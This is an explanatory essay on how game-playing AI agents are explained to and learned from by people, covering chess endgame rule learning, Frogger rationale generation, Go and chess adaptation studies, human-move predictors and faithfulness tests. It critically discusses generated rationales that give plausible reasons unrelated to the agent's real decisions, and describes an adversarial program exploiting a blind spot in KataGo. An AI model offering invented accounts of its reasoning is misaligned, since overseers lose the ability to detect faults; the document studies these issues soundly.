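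He then ranked the results by how well a person could understand them. Unstructured learning from the database was poor, structured learning from the database was good, and structured learning from the expert was excellent. He didn't test unstructured learning from an expert. He attributed the ranking to the temptation to patch features when working from a database. When a rule failed on a single position, he could alter a feature until the failure went away, which made the features cumbersome and opaque. With Kopec as the only judge, each feature had to follow Kopec's own idea closely enough for Kopec to say what was wrong with it.

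These results are hard to compare because the "good" one comes from king and pawn against king and the "excellent" one from the harder ending, and the ranking is Shapiro's own judgement. Experts also supplied wrong examples, which he calls a major annoyance, although he found them fairly easily because they eventually contradicted other examples.

A rule can classify a position correctly for the wrong reason. In one position, Black's rook has just checkmated White's king, which stands in the corner directly in front of its own pawn. The rule correctly classified the position as not won, but only because the king occupied the square the pawn needed. A student who asked why White wasn't winning would be told that the pawn's promotion was delayed, when White had already lost. This didn't bother the experts at first, because nobody looks for checkmate when judging an ending like this. Shapiro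 suggested letting the expert impose conditions on the rule, such as requiring it to include a test for checkmate.

For the most complex endings, there may be no expert who can divide up the problem. Michie and Hayes-Michie therefore wanted programs to invent the intermediate concepts, and they reported good progress with DUCE and CIGOL, two algorithms by their colleague Muggleton. In *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases*, Sadikov and Bratko (2006) proposed a method that automatically divides an ending into stages and learns a separate evaluation for each. They wanted it to play like a human expert, who reaches goals reliably but not always quickly. Automatic division saves an expert a lot of work, but a player still has to recognise what a stage or an invented concept means before it can serve as a reason.

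### Learning to talk like a player

In the arcade game *Frogger*, a frog has to cross a road full of cars, then jump between moving logs to cross a river. *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) used the game to generate explanations of a program's moves "as if a human had performed the behavior". Twelve people played while thinking aloud and matched their remarks to their moves, which gave 225 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to write a grammar that could produce many similar sentences. It chose a sentence according to the position, the move and the resulting position.

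The researchers trained an *encoder-decoder network*, a type then common in machine translation, on the grammar's output. The encoder turns a sequence of symbols, in this case the board and the move, into a set of numbers. The decoder uses those numbers to write a sentence one word at a time. They counted a sentence as accurate if it matched the grammar's rule for that situation.

| Cars and logs on the map | Network | Always the most common rule | Random sentence |
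|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 78% | 17% | 0% |
| 50% | 69% | 20% | 0% |
| 75% | 80% | 18% | 0% |

The network had clearly learned when each kind of remark was appropriate. "Accurate" here means faithful to the grammar, which the researchers based on what 12 people said about their own play.

They then asked 53 adults to imagine depending on robots to fetch their food across a dangerous field, and showed them three robots that moved identically. One gave rationales from the network, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed utility values. Participants most often ranked the rationalising robot first and the numerical one last. The comparison favoured the rationalising robot, because neither of the others gave a reason in words. The numerical robot's low ranking is still interesting, because a learning agent chooses its moves by comparing numbers of that kind.

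The next version dropped the grammar. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues describe it in two papers. *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents* presents it as a way to make computer-controlled teammates less frustrating, and *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) gives a fuller account and adds a second experiment. The main experiment has the same participants and statistics in both papers, so it counts as one result.

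After every move, the game paused for ten seconds and switched on the player's microphone. Software transcribed the player's explanation of the move, and the player could correct the text at once or while watching a replay. Sixty people spent about 36 minutes each and explained more than 2,000 moves in total. Their explanations went to the network without further editing, and some transcription errors remained. One of the network's published rationales includes "if the law goes to the right of the screen", presumably because the software had transcribed "log" as "law".

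The researchers call this thinking aloud, but the players explained each move after making it, and the game prompted them to give reasons. Ericsson and Simon would expect reports made so soon after a move to be fairly accurate about what the players had noticed, but less accurate about why they chose the move.

The network's input was a list of the objects on the board, the frog's position, the lives remaining and the latest move. The *focused view* included only a seven-by-seven window around the frog, while the *complete view* included the whole board. In the complete view, each square had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a dummy value so that the network would not rely on accidental patterns. For the same step to the right, the focused version generated an explanation that mentioned cars to the left and in front, and the complete version generated one about a more central position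 leaving more time to react.

The researchers recruited 128 people, half for each version, and showed them five short clips. Each clip came with the network's rationale, a random one from the players' explanations, and the one three researchers had agreed was the best human explanation. People rated on a five-point scale whether each rationale gave them confidence in the character, seemed human, justified the move and helped them understand it. The network's rationales beat the random ones on all four measures, by an estimated 1.9 points, and the best human explanations beat the network's.

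A random rationale is a weak baseline, as Ehsan and colleagues admit, because it may describe logs when the frog is among cars. A harder test would have used a human explanation of the same kind of move from a similar position on the board.

In the second experiment, 65 other people compared the two versions directly. They preferred the complete view by 48 to 15 for confidence in the agent, by 46 to 17 for explaining a mistake, and by 45 to 18 for explaining an unexpected move. Many thought it showed more planning.

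### The objection to generated rationales

The network receives the board and the move but nothing from the agent's own calculation. If two agents make the same move in the same position, one using values it learned by trial and error and the other following a fixed list of instructions, the network can't tell them apart, so its rationale can't show how their reasons differ. The rationale describes how Frogger players would explain the move.

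The rating experiment completely separated the rationales from the agent's play. According to Ehsan and colleagues, human players made the moves in the clips, so people who agreed that a rationale helped them understand "why the agent behaved as it did" were judging an explanation of what a person had done. Vice's report on the research, however, described spectators watching the AI agent play.

The preference for the complete view is also awkward. The researchers had found that an agent could learn to play well while seeing only a limited window around the frog. It learned by *tabular Q-learning*, which stores a value for each action in each situation and updates it from experience. During play, it looks up these values and takes the best action. If the complete-view rationales accompanied its moves, they could cite a log that the agent couldn't see, and they would suggest that it plans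 ahead during play, which it doesn't. People might well still prefer them. One rater reported judging whether a rationale was understandable by asking, "Are these the same reasons I would [give] for this action?"

Ehsan and colleagues write in their 2019 paper that the rationales do not necessarily reveal the agent's true decision process, and in their paper on game-playing agents they say the same without the word "necessarily". They argue that people often lack access to their own reasons too. When pressed, people come up with something plausible, and listeners accept it as some insight into the speaker's mind. An agent that communicates this way may be easier for non-experts to understand and may gain their confidence and goodwill. Mark Riedl, who led the project, told Vice that people want to use technology when they trust it to do what it is supposed to do. Rationales are also quick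 to produce, and the researchers say that other methods can supplement them when people need a more accurate explanation.

Nisbett and Wilson would agree with the premise about people. But a person who guesses at their own reasons has roughly the same senses, needs and fears as the listener, so even a guess may help the listener predict what that person will do next. A Frogger agent shares none of these with its audience. Its rationale might still help people predict its moves, but someone would have to test that.

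How much this matters depends on the use. An invented reason does little harm if it comes from a computer-controlled teammate and makes a game more enjoyable. Riedl gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes unexpectedly, and says he would feel more comfortable if he could ask it why. A network trained on drivers' remarks could give him a reassuring answer even if the car had changed lanes because of a fault. One participant in the second experiment preferred detailed rationales after a mistake in order to "fix a problem within that reasoning", but the agent never used the reasoning that these rationales describe.

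In 2017, Ehsan and colleagues proposed adding more and more error to the rationales to see when people's confidence began to fall. If confidence stayed high despite the errors, that would be good for rapport but would make it harder to rely on the explanations to detect a faulty agent.

### Strategies learned as programs

Other researchers skip the players' statements and learn a readable strategy directly from records of play. In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) write chess tactics as logical rules. Their rule for a fork, for example, recommends moving a piece to a square from which it attacks two enemy pieces. The learning program builds rules from a fixed vocabulary of such conditions. It searches for rules that match moves the chosen players made and exclude moves they did not make.

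The researchers evaluate a rule by its *coverage*, the share of positions in which it applies, and its *divergence*, which measures how far its suggestions are from the moves in the record. If σ(a) is the probability that the rule gives to move a, and d(a, b) is the distance between that move and the recorded move b, then

divergence = the average of Σ σ(a) d(a, b) over the positions where the rule applies.

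The sum runs over the legal moves, and a chess engine supplies the distances.

Krishnan and colleagues trained the system on 1,297 moves from beginners' online games and tested it on 100 others. When they used Stockfish to measure the distances, the learned rules imitated the beginners better than random moves did. This is a modest result, since even beginners capture an undefended queen more often than chance. The rules describe the choices of weak human players, not those of an engine. The same method could be trained on an engine's moves, but a vocabulary of forks and similar tactics might miss most of what makes the engine strong. They chose logical rules partly because people generally regard them as interpretable, but they leave it to future work to test whether players understand these rules or play better with them.

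The same paper also describes a system that uses a *transformer*, the type of network behind current language models, to write short programs that control a robot on a grid. On five of six tasks, its best program did as well as or better than an earlier method's average result. It tried at most 63 programs per task, while the earlier method tried between 295 and more than 30,000. Such a program explains the robot's behaviour faithfully because it is what controls the robot, so there is no separate black-box agent to misdescribe. This is close to Michie's remedy of building the agent to be readable.

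In *Towards Cognitive-Plausible Explanations for Board Game Agents with Genetic Programming*, Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues start from an existing agent that played noughts and crosses by searching through possible continuations. They collected 319 positions, with the agent's replies, from 100 games against a random opponent. Their system evolved small programs that each test one or more squares, such as whether the agent has a piece in the top-left corner. A decision tree then linked combinations of these tests to the agent's moves. The tree used only 21 of the 1,000 programs. In one example, the agent has pieces on the top two squares of the left column and the bottom square is empty, so the tree selects the bottom square.

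A player would give the same reason, but the agent chose the move by searching, which the tree doesn't do. Eberhardinger and colleagues also don't report how often the tree predicts the agent's moves in games outside its training data.

They used GPT-4o, a language model, to translate the tests into English, which caused a further problem. In another of their published examples, the answers say that the top-right square is both occupied and empty. The underlying program is consistent because it checks whether that square is occupied or the one below it is empty, but the English version leaves out the second possibility. Someone who read only the English would blame the agent or the tree for a contradiction that came from the translation.

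The method failed on Connect 4, in which players drop pieces into columns and try to line up four. From 439 positions, the system kept 379 programs, and the researchers found the resulting tree incomprehensible. Many of the programs looked at only one or two squares. The researchers propose giving the system the rules of the game and larger building blocks, such as counting pieces. Connect 4 players could suggest other building blocks, since they already think about rows of three with an open end and about who will be forced to play beneath that end. The master who proposed "king constrained" supplied such a concept for the bishop and knight.

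## Comparing the agent's play with human play

Researchers can compare the agent's moves with those of skilled players to find where they differ, then ask a grandmaster about those moves. They don't have time to ask about every move, and most moves don't need explaining. When the agent recaptures a queen, for example, any player would do the same and knows why. The comparison also helps researchers check the answers. If a player says that the agent pushes its edge pawn unusually early, they can count how often the agent does so and how often grandmasters do.

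Agents are convenient to study because, as ChessBase points out, a network never gets tired and researchers can run it through hundreds of thousands of games. It is harder to know what to count when comparing its play with human play.

### Four measures

The *rate of agreement* is the share of positions in which a player chooses the agent's preferred move. It counts all disagreements equally, so a move almost as good as the agent's lowers the rate as much as one that gives away a queen. The rate also depends on the choice of positions, since forced recaptures raise it and quiet positions with several equally good moves lower it.

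*How AI changed the way Go players think* (Digital Watch) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player, matches AI's choices more than 37 per cent of the time. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that about 40 per cent of the moves in its sample of professional games since 1950 matched the choice of KataGo, a leading Go program. These figures do not show that the average professional since 1950 has played more like an AI than Shin Jin-seo does, because the 40 per cent covers only the first 60 moves of each game, and the 37 per cent may include later moves or come from a different program.

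A low rate of agreement doesn't imply a large difference in strength either. According to Lantz, Shin Jin-seo lost the first game of a match against KataGo and won the next two. He had a two-stone handicap, which is worth roughly one extra move at the start.

*Average loss per move* takes account of how much worse the player's choice was. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, call their version the Human-AI Gap. If W(p) is the agent's estimate of the chance that the player who has just moved will win from position p, then

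loss = W(position after the agent's preferred move) − W(position after the player's move).

If the agent's move gives a 58 per cent chance of winning and the player's gives 55, the loss is three percentage points. For 1.36 million moves by Korean professionals, the mean loss was 3.49 points but the median was only 1.68, so a minority of moves with large losses account for much of the average. Two players can have the same average loss even if one plays steadily and the other plays very well between blunders.

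The agent supplies both the preferred move and the scores, so its own loss is close to zero, and this measure can't reveal the agent's mistakes. The measure also misses bad moves in games that are already decided. A Go player who is certain to win can give up a lot of territory without much effect on the estimated chance of winning.

The *frequency of a pattern* is closer to the way players talk, but someone first has to define the pattern for a computer. Piette, Stephenson and colleagues (2021), in *General Board Game Concepts*, describe 428 concepts built into Ludii, a program that can play many board games. They named the concepts as players or game designers would. In Havannah, for example, a player can win by connecting parts of the board's edge or by closing a loop. In games of random moves, 27 per cent of wins were connections and 73 per cent were loops. Piette and colleagues warn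 that the frequencies depend on which agent is playing as well as on the game.

Frequencies also depend on how often suitable positions arise, which is the difficulty with the comparisons in *Game Changer*.

*Novelty* measures how early a game departs from all previous ones. Shin and colleagues (2023) find the first move that produces a sequence not present in any earlier game in their collection. If this is move m, the game scores 60 − m, so a game that departs at move 8 scores 52. Novelty does not measure quality, since a stone placed at random would score very well. A move may also be new to the collection but familiar to players who have studied it in private.

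### A 1978 endgame, move by move

With a complete database, a researcher can measure loss exactly. In 1978 József Pinter and David Bronstein reached the ending that Roycroft later studied, with Bronstein's two bishops against Pinter's knight. Thompson's results came five years later, so neither player could have known the true value of any position.

If both sides play perfectly, the depth falls by one with each of the attacker's moves. The depth falls by less, or even rises, when the attacker makes a mistake, and falls by more when the defender makes one. Anyone with the database can mark every mistake by both players in the game.

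The ending began as a win in 54 moves. This is longer than the fifty-move rule allows, so perfect defence would have drawn. Pinter's defence wasn't perfect, because he headed too quickly for the defensive position that Kling and Horwitz had described. Before his 79th move, Bronstein needed 35 moves to win, but that move raised the number to 45. The game ended in a draw under the fifty-move rule.

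The numbers 35 and 45 measure exactly how bad Bronstein's move was, but they don't explain what was wrong with it. A bishop may have given up control of a square and let the knight return to its post, or the king may have been needed elsewhere. Roycroft's concept of the knight's distance could help find the reason. If the knight could get back sooner after the 79th move than after the best move, the loss of control would be a reasonable explanation, though it would still need testing in other positions.

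The description of Pinter's error, "heading too quickly for a known defensive position", also comes from chess knowledge. The database records only that the win got shorter. Hurrying may have shortened it because, in Roycroft's phases, the defender in the longest wins gives up the centre slowly. Pinter had good reason to hurry, since the position was still considered safe in chess books.

Jansen (1992), in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, applied this kind of measurement to 24 master games with queen against rook. He then wrote programs that used a database but chose their moves partly to make human errors more likely. People made larger errors on average against these programs than against a standard database program. The move with the greatest depth is therefore not always the hardest for a human to answer. It is a mistake to explain a standard database program's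 defence as an attempt to set problems for the opponent, because the program chooses moves by depth and not by how difficult they are for a human.

### Move 37

The best-known example of an agent departing from human practice is move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, on 10 March 2016. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Professionals often press on a stone this way from the fourth line, but from the fifth, the move seemed to let the opponent take too much territory along the side. Michael Redmond, the professional commentating in English, called it very strange, and his co-commentator thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

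The commentators were right that it was not a move a human would play. AlphaGo, unlike AlphaZero, had first learned to predict human moves, and DeepMind put its estimate that a human would choose this one at about one in ten thousand. A researcher can express such a figure as

surprise = −log₂ P(move),

where P is the estimated probability that a skilled player would make the move. A move that half of all players would choose has a surprise of one bit. Move 37 has about 13.

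Strangeness is a good way to decide which moves to ask about, but the commentators were wrong to also treat it as evidence of low quality. Human practice is a reasonable guide to the quality of a human player's moves, but much less so when an agent is stronger than the people who established the practice.

AlphaGo played the move because its search rated the results higher than those of more usual moves. That explanation is accurate but of little use to a player, like "this move has the greatest depth". Professionals have since explained the move by pointing to how the stone worked with others across the board. That may well be why it was good, but they gave most of these explanations after they knew who had won.

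### Go professionals after AlphaGo

If players had learned to understand AlphaGo, their own play would probably have changed. Shin and colleagues (2020) used the program Leela Zero to score moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. The average loss hardly changed after AlphaGo beat Lee, but it fell clearly after October 2017, when Leela Zero became freely available. The improvement came in the first 50 moves of each game, with none visible between moves 51 and 140.

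Shin and colleagues think the difference lay in what players could see. Players had seen only AlphaGo's moves. With Leela Zero and the study tools that followed, they could try any alternative and see the program's reply and its estimate of the result. Shin and colleagues call this observing the AI's "reasoning processes" and conclude that explanation matters for learning.

This is plausible, although continuations and percentages are "reasoning" only in a loose sense. Players also gained far more examples and could ask about positions from their own games. As in Roycroft's experiment, it is hard to separate the effect of access from that of extra time. Shin and colleagues found that professionals doing military service, and so without access to the programs, showed no improvement, but those players probably also had less time for Go.

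Another difficulty is that professionals learned from Leela Zero and their moves were also scored with it. A professional who copied one of its habits would score better even if the habit was useless. The 2023 study partly avoids this by using KataGo, but KataGo also learned through self-play and may favor some of the same moves.

That study covers 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of professionals' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of strong programs in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game.

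Shin and colleagues then compared the first novel move of each game with the other moves, allowing for differences between players and between stages of the game. Before 2016, the novel moves were worse by 0.61 percentage points on average. Afterwards, they improved by 0.52 points more than the others did, but were still about 0.09 points worse. The study's title suggests that novelty helped to cause the improvement, but Shin and colleagues leave that question open in their discussion.

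They also tested whether professionals had simply memorised the program's moves:

- When they removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed a similar improvement.
- Quality rose between moves 21 and 50 as well. By move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence not seen before, so players could hardly have memorised the answers.
- Players also improved in their replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's choices.
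- Adding 600,000 moves from games between AIs to the earlier records hardly changed the rise in novelty, so most of the new sequences were not direct copies of those games.

These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but they do little to rule out looser imitation. A player might remember the program's second choice, or copy a local pattern of stones without knowing when it works. Either would count as a departure from KataGo's preferred move and could still be an improvement.

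### A measure of how play is connected

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked for a change in style. They used KataGo to estimate who would end up owning each point on the board, then added a stone at random and measured how the estimates shifted. The link between two groups of stones or disputed areas grows with the absolute value of the average of ΔᵢΔⱼ over many trials, where Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the shifts for each. The link weakens with distance and also depends on factors such as how close the groups are to capture.

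The links form a matrix, and Cerioli and colleagues call its largest eigenvalue *tension*. Tension is high when many parts of the board depend on one another, so that a player can't settle one fight without affecting others. In games since 2016, professionals have sustained more tension than their predecessors did. Tension peaks in the middlegame, and around that peak they sustain only slightly less than Leela Zero does.

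Other results make it less clear that professionals now play like engines. Random moves produce the highest tension for most of the game, because they leave weak groups everywhere. Among human players, tension falls as skill rises. High tension can therefore result from either sophisticated coordination or disorder, and Cerioli and colleagues needed further measures to tell these apart. Modern professionals also play slightly closer to the previous move and farther from the edge than earlier ones did, which makes them less like the mixed group of tournament programs in the study.

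The timing is also awkward, because tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007 and began to rise after 2008, well before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues note that the rise coincides with early search programs such as Crazy Stone, but those programs were still much weaker than professionals, who had less reason to copy them. Wider access to game records and online play may have contributed. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) uses more than four centuries of professional games to study how openings reflect changes in the way players get information, including changes that came before AI.

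### Did chess players adopt AlphaZero's ideas?

The economists Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied top chess players before and after AlphaZero appeared. According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), they found that Magnus Carlsen, the player with the highest classical rating in history, learned and adopted new ideas from AlphaZero. They thought other players might have done so too.

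The idea they emphasise is advancing the *h-pawn*, the pawn on the edge of the board nearer the kings' starting squares. The advanced pawn can take squares away from a castled king and remain a threat for the rest of the game. ChessBase's *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)* agrees that neural-network engines made this advance popular but says the idea is not new. Newer engines value it more highly than older ones did. Players may therefore have learned to judge better when a known idea works, which a count of novel moves would miss.

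Marginal Revolution's post gives two reasons to doubt the size of the effect: Carlsen has lost games since his unbeaten year in 2019, and AlphaZero has contributed much less to the quality of play than internet chess or ordinary endgame study with standard engines. These are an informed observer's opinions, not measurements, but they point to a real gap in the argument. Carlsen's play could have changed because of AlphaZero, because of other engines with similar preferences, or because his team found the ideas independently.

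Carlsen has called AlphaZero an inspiration for his transformation as a player, according to The Decoder. Nisbett and Wilson would be wary of this claim because he is explaining what caused his own behaviour. His account is still better evidence than his moves alone, because players usually know which games they studied, even if they can't say how much each one affected them.

### Programs that predict human moves

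To find an agent's unusual moves, a researcher needs an estimate of what people would have played. Past games provide one for common openings, but by the middlegame the exact position is usually new. A program trained on human games can estimate what people would play in these new positions.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a chess program trained to choose the move a human at a given level would play. The paper treats playing well and playing like a person as separate goals. Maia used a separate network for each rating range, while *Maia-2* (2024) covers all levels with one model. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a third version, trained on online blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025. *Matilda* (2026) calls this version the most accurate predictor of human moves in chess. KataGo has a similar network for Go that can imitate players of a given strength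 and period.

Suppose an engine makes a move that Maia-2 gives a 2 per cent probability for weak players and 40 per cent for its strongest group. People probably learn to find the move as they improve, so the researcher can ask any good player about it. If the probability stays near zero at every level, the researcher needs someone who has studied the engine. With the Go network, one could also check whether a move that would have been surprising in 2010 had become ordinary by 2020. But Maia-2 puts everyone rated 2000 or above into one group, from strong amateurs to grandmasters, so a low probability doesn't show that a grandmaster would be surprised.

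Models predict human moves correctly only about half the time. *Otter* (2026) reports 55.23 per cent accuracy for a model that takes account of time and the game's earlier moves. It lists Maia-2 at 53.25 per cent, but that figure comes from Maia-2's own publication, so the gap of about two points is not a strict head-to-head comparison. The comparison with Otter's basic version, which uses only the current position and scored 47.61 per cent, is more informative. It suggests that people's moves depend on more than the position.

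Even a perfect model of human play would not predict moves with 100 per cent accuracy. If 60 per cent of players would choose one move in a position and 40 per cent another, a model that always predicts the first will be wrong four times in ten. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises move accuracy for missing this variability. Anyone using these models to find surprising moves should therefore look at every move's probability, not just the top prediction.

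The models also do not explain how people think. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) notes that Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind human decisions. Maia learns which moves people tend to make, and it could predict a move correctly without representing any of the player's reasons for it.

### The same move for different reasons

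A chess experiment shows that identical moves can have very different causes. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied more than a million positions where Maia-2 predicts a serious blunder when told to imitate a weak player, but the best move when told to imitate a strong one. A beginner who blunders has presumably missed a threat, and one might expect a program imitating the beginner to miss it too.

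Jiao and colleagues tested this with *probes*, simple models trained to detect whether a concept can be read from a network's internal activity. The probes covered 172 chess concepts, including threats to particular pieces. They averaged about 96 per cent accuracy, which hardly changed with the level of player Maia-2 was imitating. The information about the threat was still in the network's activity when the program predicted the blunder.

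They then retrained only the final layer, which turns the network's internal activity into a choice of move. In the lowest range of ratings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent in positions the layer had not been trained on. The rest of the network was unchanged, so its internal activity must have contained enough information to choose much better moves.

This doesn't prove that Maia-2 "saw" the threat as a player does. A probe can detect information that the network never uses, and the retrained layer had been trained on the right answers in similar positions. Jiao and colleagues also chose positions where they knew the program could find the best move at a higher setting. Even so, "it didn't notice the threat" is a poor explanation of the program's blunder, though it may be the right one for the beginner whose move the program predicted.

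The same doubt applies to agreement between people and agents. In September 2020, a 13-year-old Go professional secretly used an AI program in an online tournament game, and she later confessed. Her average loss in the first 50 moves was 1.02 percentage points, compared with 2.35 in her other games. Shin and colleagues present this as evidence that their measure can detect cheating. The case also shows that the measure can't distinguish understanding from copying, since a player who had mastered the program's ideas would produce the same improvement.

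Honest players also copy moves. Stanford University's *Study reveals how cultural factors influence chess move choice* describes research on master-level openings from 1971 to 2019. In one opening, players copied moves associated with winning more often than chance would predict, and in another they copied top players' moves from famous games. A grandmaster who pushes the h-pawn may therefore have copied Carlsen, who may have copied AlphaZero. All three could make the same move even if only one of them, or none, had worked out its purpose.

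Nam Chi-hyung, a Go professor at Myongji University, thinks professionals are in much this position. *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* quotes her saying that top players "haven't yet been able to deduce the general principles behind AI moves". Their moves have improved, but they may have learned many local lessons that work well without finding a general idea that connects them.

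A researcher choosing an expert should therefore look at how the player responds when copying the agent no longer helps, for example after an opponent's unusual reply, rather than rely on how often the player's moves match the agent's. Good play in these positions suggests some understanding of them. The player's ability to predict the agent's next move has to be tested separately.

### Speed, perception and memory

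Some differences between agents and human players have little to do with strategy. A human StarCraft player has to move the camera to see different parts of the map and has only two hands for giving orders. The AlphaStar agents that beat TLO and MaNa could see everything visible to their side without moving a camera, and could then coordinate attacks from several directions with a precision that is very difficult for a person. If an agent keeps building a unit that works best with such control, the unit may be valuable only to a player with the agent's abilities, and a commentator might mistakenly say that the agent has discovered the unit's true value.

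Time also matters in board games. *Chessformer* leaves moves made under time pressure out of its training data because a hurried move is a poor example of how someone normally plays. A researcher who compares an engine with grandmasters in blitz games may find many differences that would disappear if the grandmasters had an hour to think.

Memory has a similar effect. Cerioli and colleagues found that in balanced Go positions, professionals' error rates rise steadily through the late middlegame as unresolved fights accumulate, while the tournament programs' error rates seem to stay low. A professional may settle a fight early because keeping track of it would be too difficult, even if leaving it open is objectively better. An agent without that difficulty can leave it open. Someone who compares the two moves might conclude that the agent values flexibility more than people do, when the professional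 values it just as much but can't keep track of as many unresolved fights.

A researcher can test some of these explanations by giving players more time, letting them analyse on a second board as Roycroft did, or reducing the agent's search, and then checking whether the players' choices and the agent's become more alike. If the difference disappears, it probably came from limits on calculation or memory. If players still reject the agent's move after a long analysis, that move is a much better one to ask about in an interview.

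## Testing whether an explanation is true of the agent

Suppose a grandmaster explains one of the agent's strange moves and other grandmasters find the explanation convincing. It is then plausible, but it may not be faithful. Researchers can put it through four tests, in rough order of strength:

1. Use the explanation to predict the agent's moves in new positions.
2. Use it to predict how the agent's choice changes when one feature of the position changes.
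3. Play successfully by following it.
4. Check it against the agent's internals.

The first three tests only require being able to run the agent. The fourth requires access to the network or program itself, so outsiders can apply it to Stockfish, Leela or KataGo but not to AlphaZero.

Passing the first three tests doesn't guarantee that an explanation is faithful. Shapiro's rule for king and pawn against king would pass all three, although its features weren't used to build the database.

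### Predicting the agent's moves

A raw prediction score can be very misleading. In this invented example, an agent plays the ordinary strong move in 70 out of 100 positions and something surprising in the other 30. Three people predict its moves:

| Invented figures | Ordinary moves predicted | Surprising moves predicted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player | 68 of 70 (97%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 74% |
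| Second player | 60 of 70 (86%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 75% |
| Someone who always predicts the ordinary move | 70 of 70 (100%) | 0 of 30 (0%) | 70% |

Anyone who knows chess could score 70 per cent without having seen the agent, so the first player's 74 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. In the 30 positions where an explanation matters, the first player is right only one time in five. The second player understands the surprising moves much better but scores only one point more overall.

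A common correction is to measure the improvement over a baseline. If s is the player's score and b is the score from always predicting the ordinary move, then

skill = (s − b) / (1 − b).

This gives 13 per cent for the first player and 17 per cent for the second, which is less misleading but still obscures most of the difference between them. It's better to report the two groups of positions separately.

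The researcher has to decide what the ordinary move is before seeing the agent's choice. Otherwise, the researcher may call a move surprising only when the player failed to predict it. Another engine or a model of human play, such as Maia-2, could supply the ordinary move. The researcher also needs enough surprising positions. If the player predicts 6 out of 30 moves correctly, their true success rate could easily be anywhere from 8 to 39 per cent.

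Players should also be able to say that their explanation doesn't apply to a position. An explanation of why an agent pushes its edge pawn doesn't apply to a rook ending without pawns, so a wrong guess there would not count against it. But the researcher should record how often players say this, since an explanation that applies to one position in a hundred explains very little of the agent's play, even if it is always right.

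Good predictions can also come from familiarity. After thousands of games, a player may sense what the agent will do and give a reason that played no part in the prediction. The researcher can ask the player to write down the explanation before predicting, then have someone else work out what it implies for each new position. If the player predicts well but the explanation's implications are often wrong, the player knows something about the agent that the explanation leaves out.

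### Changing one feature

Suppose a player says that an agent pushes its edge pawn because the enemy king has castled on that side. The agent may push the pawn mostly in such positions, but they differ from others in many ways, and one of those other differences could be the reason. To test the explanation, the researcher can take positions where the agent pushes the pawn, move the enemy king elsewhere, and see whether the agent still pushes it.

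The researcher also needs a change that should make no difference. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that moving the king stops the agent from pushing the pawn in 30 of 40 positions. If moving an unrelated pawn on the far side of the board also stops it in 27 of them, its choice was fragile and the king was probably not the reason. If the unrelated change stops it in only 4, the evidence for the player's explanation is strong.

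Moving a king inevitably changes other things, such as which squares it defends, whether it blocks its own rooks and whether it is exposed to check. The researcher can partly get around this by producing the same change in several ways and looking for the effect they share. An altered position may also be unlike anything the agent has met, so the agent's response may reveal little about how it normally plays. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) explains that AlphaZero's network receives the preceding positions along with the current one. A made-up position has no real history, and an invented history could itself affect the move.

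If the explanation passes, the researcher has learned that the agent's choice depends on where the king is. The reason for this may be one the player never thought of. For example, the search could find a specific line that wins only against a castled king, even if nothing in the agent represents "attack the castled king" as a general aim.

### Playing by the explanation

Roycroft won most of his games against a perfect defender, but he may have won them through calculation and memory rather than his five phases. Even when a player wins by following an explanation exactly, the win may show only that the explanation is good advice. Winning is strong evidence about the agent when the win depends on the agent behaving as the explanation predicts and the plan would otherwise be bad.

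That happened in Go, where a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). The program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is stronger than any human, yet amateurs could easily beat the program. In its most successful strategy, the program let KataGo's stones form a ring around some of its own, then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

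Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the attacking program's games and learned to use its attack himself. He then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help during play. An amateur of his strength would normally have almost no chance against it.

Pelrine's wins are good evidence that the agent wrongly evaluates certain encircled groups as safe, because that explanation led to a risky prediction. A competent human opponent would have noticed the danger and saved the group, leaving Pelrine with a lost position. The attack also worked against other strong Go programs, so the weakness was not unique to KataGo.

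Professionals had been studying with programs of this kind for about five years by then without bringing the weakness to general attention. They were using the programs to find good moves, and such rings seldom arise when both sides are trying to play well. Building one around an opponent's stones looks like a waste of time, so a player who wants to improve has no reason to try it. Studies that scored human moves with the program's own estimates could not have found the weakness either, because they assumed that the program was right. The positions were found by an opponent that was not trying to play good Go, and a human then worked out what they had in common.

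The wins don't explain why the programs misjudge the rings. One hypothesis is that the network counts the empty points next to a group by passing information from stone to stone, and that in a ring it counts some points twice. A researcher could test this by opening a gap in the ring while keeping the number of empty points the same. If the agent then judges the group correctly, that would support the hypothesis, but confirming the double counting would require examining the agent's internals.

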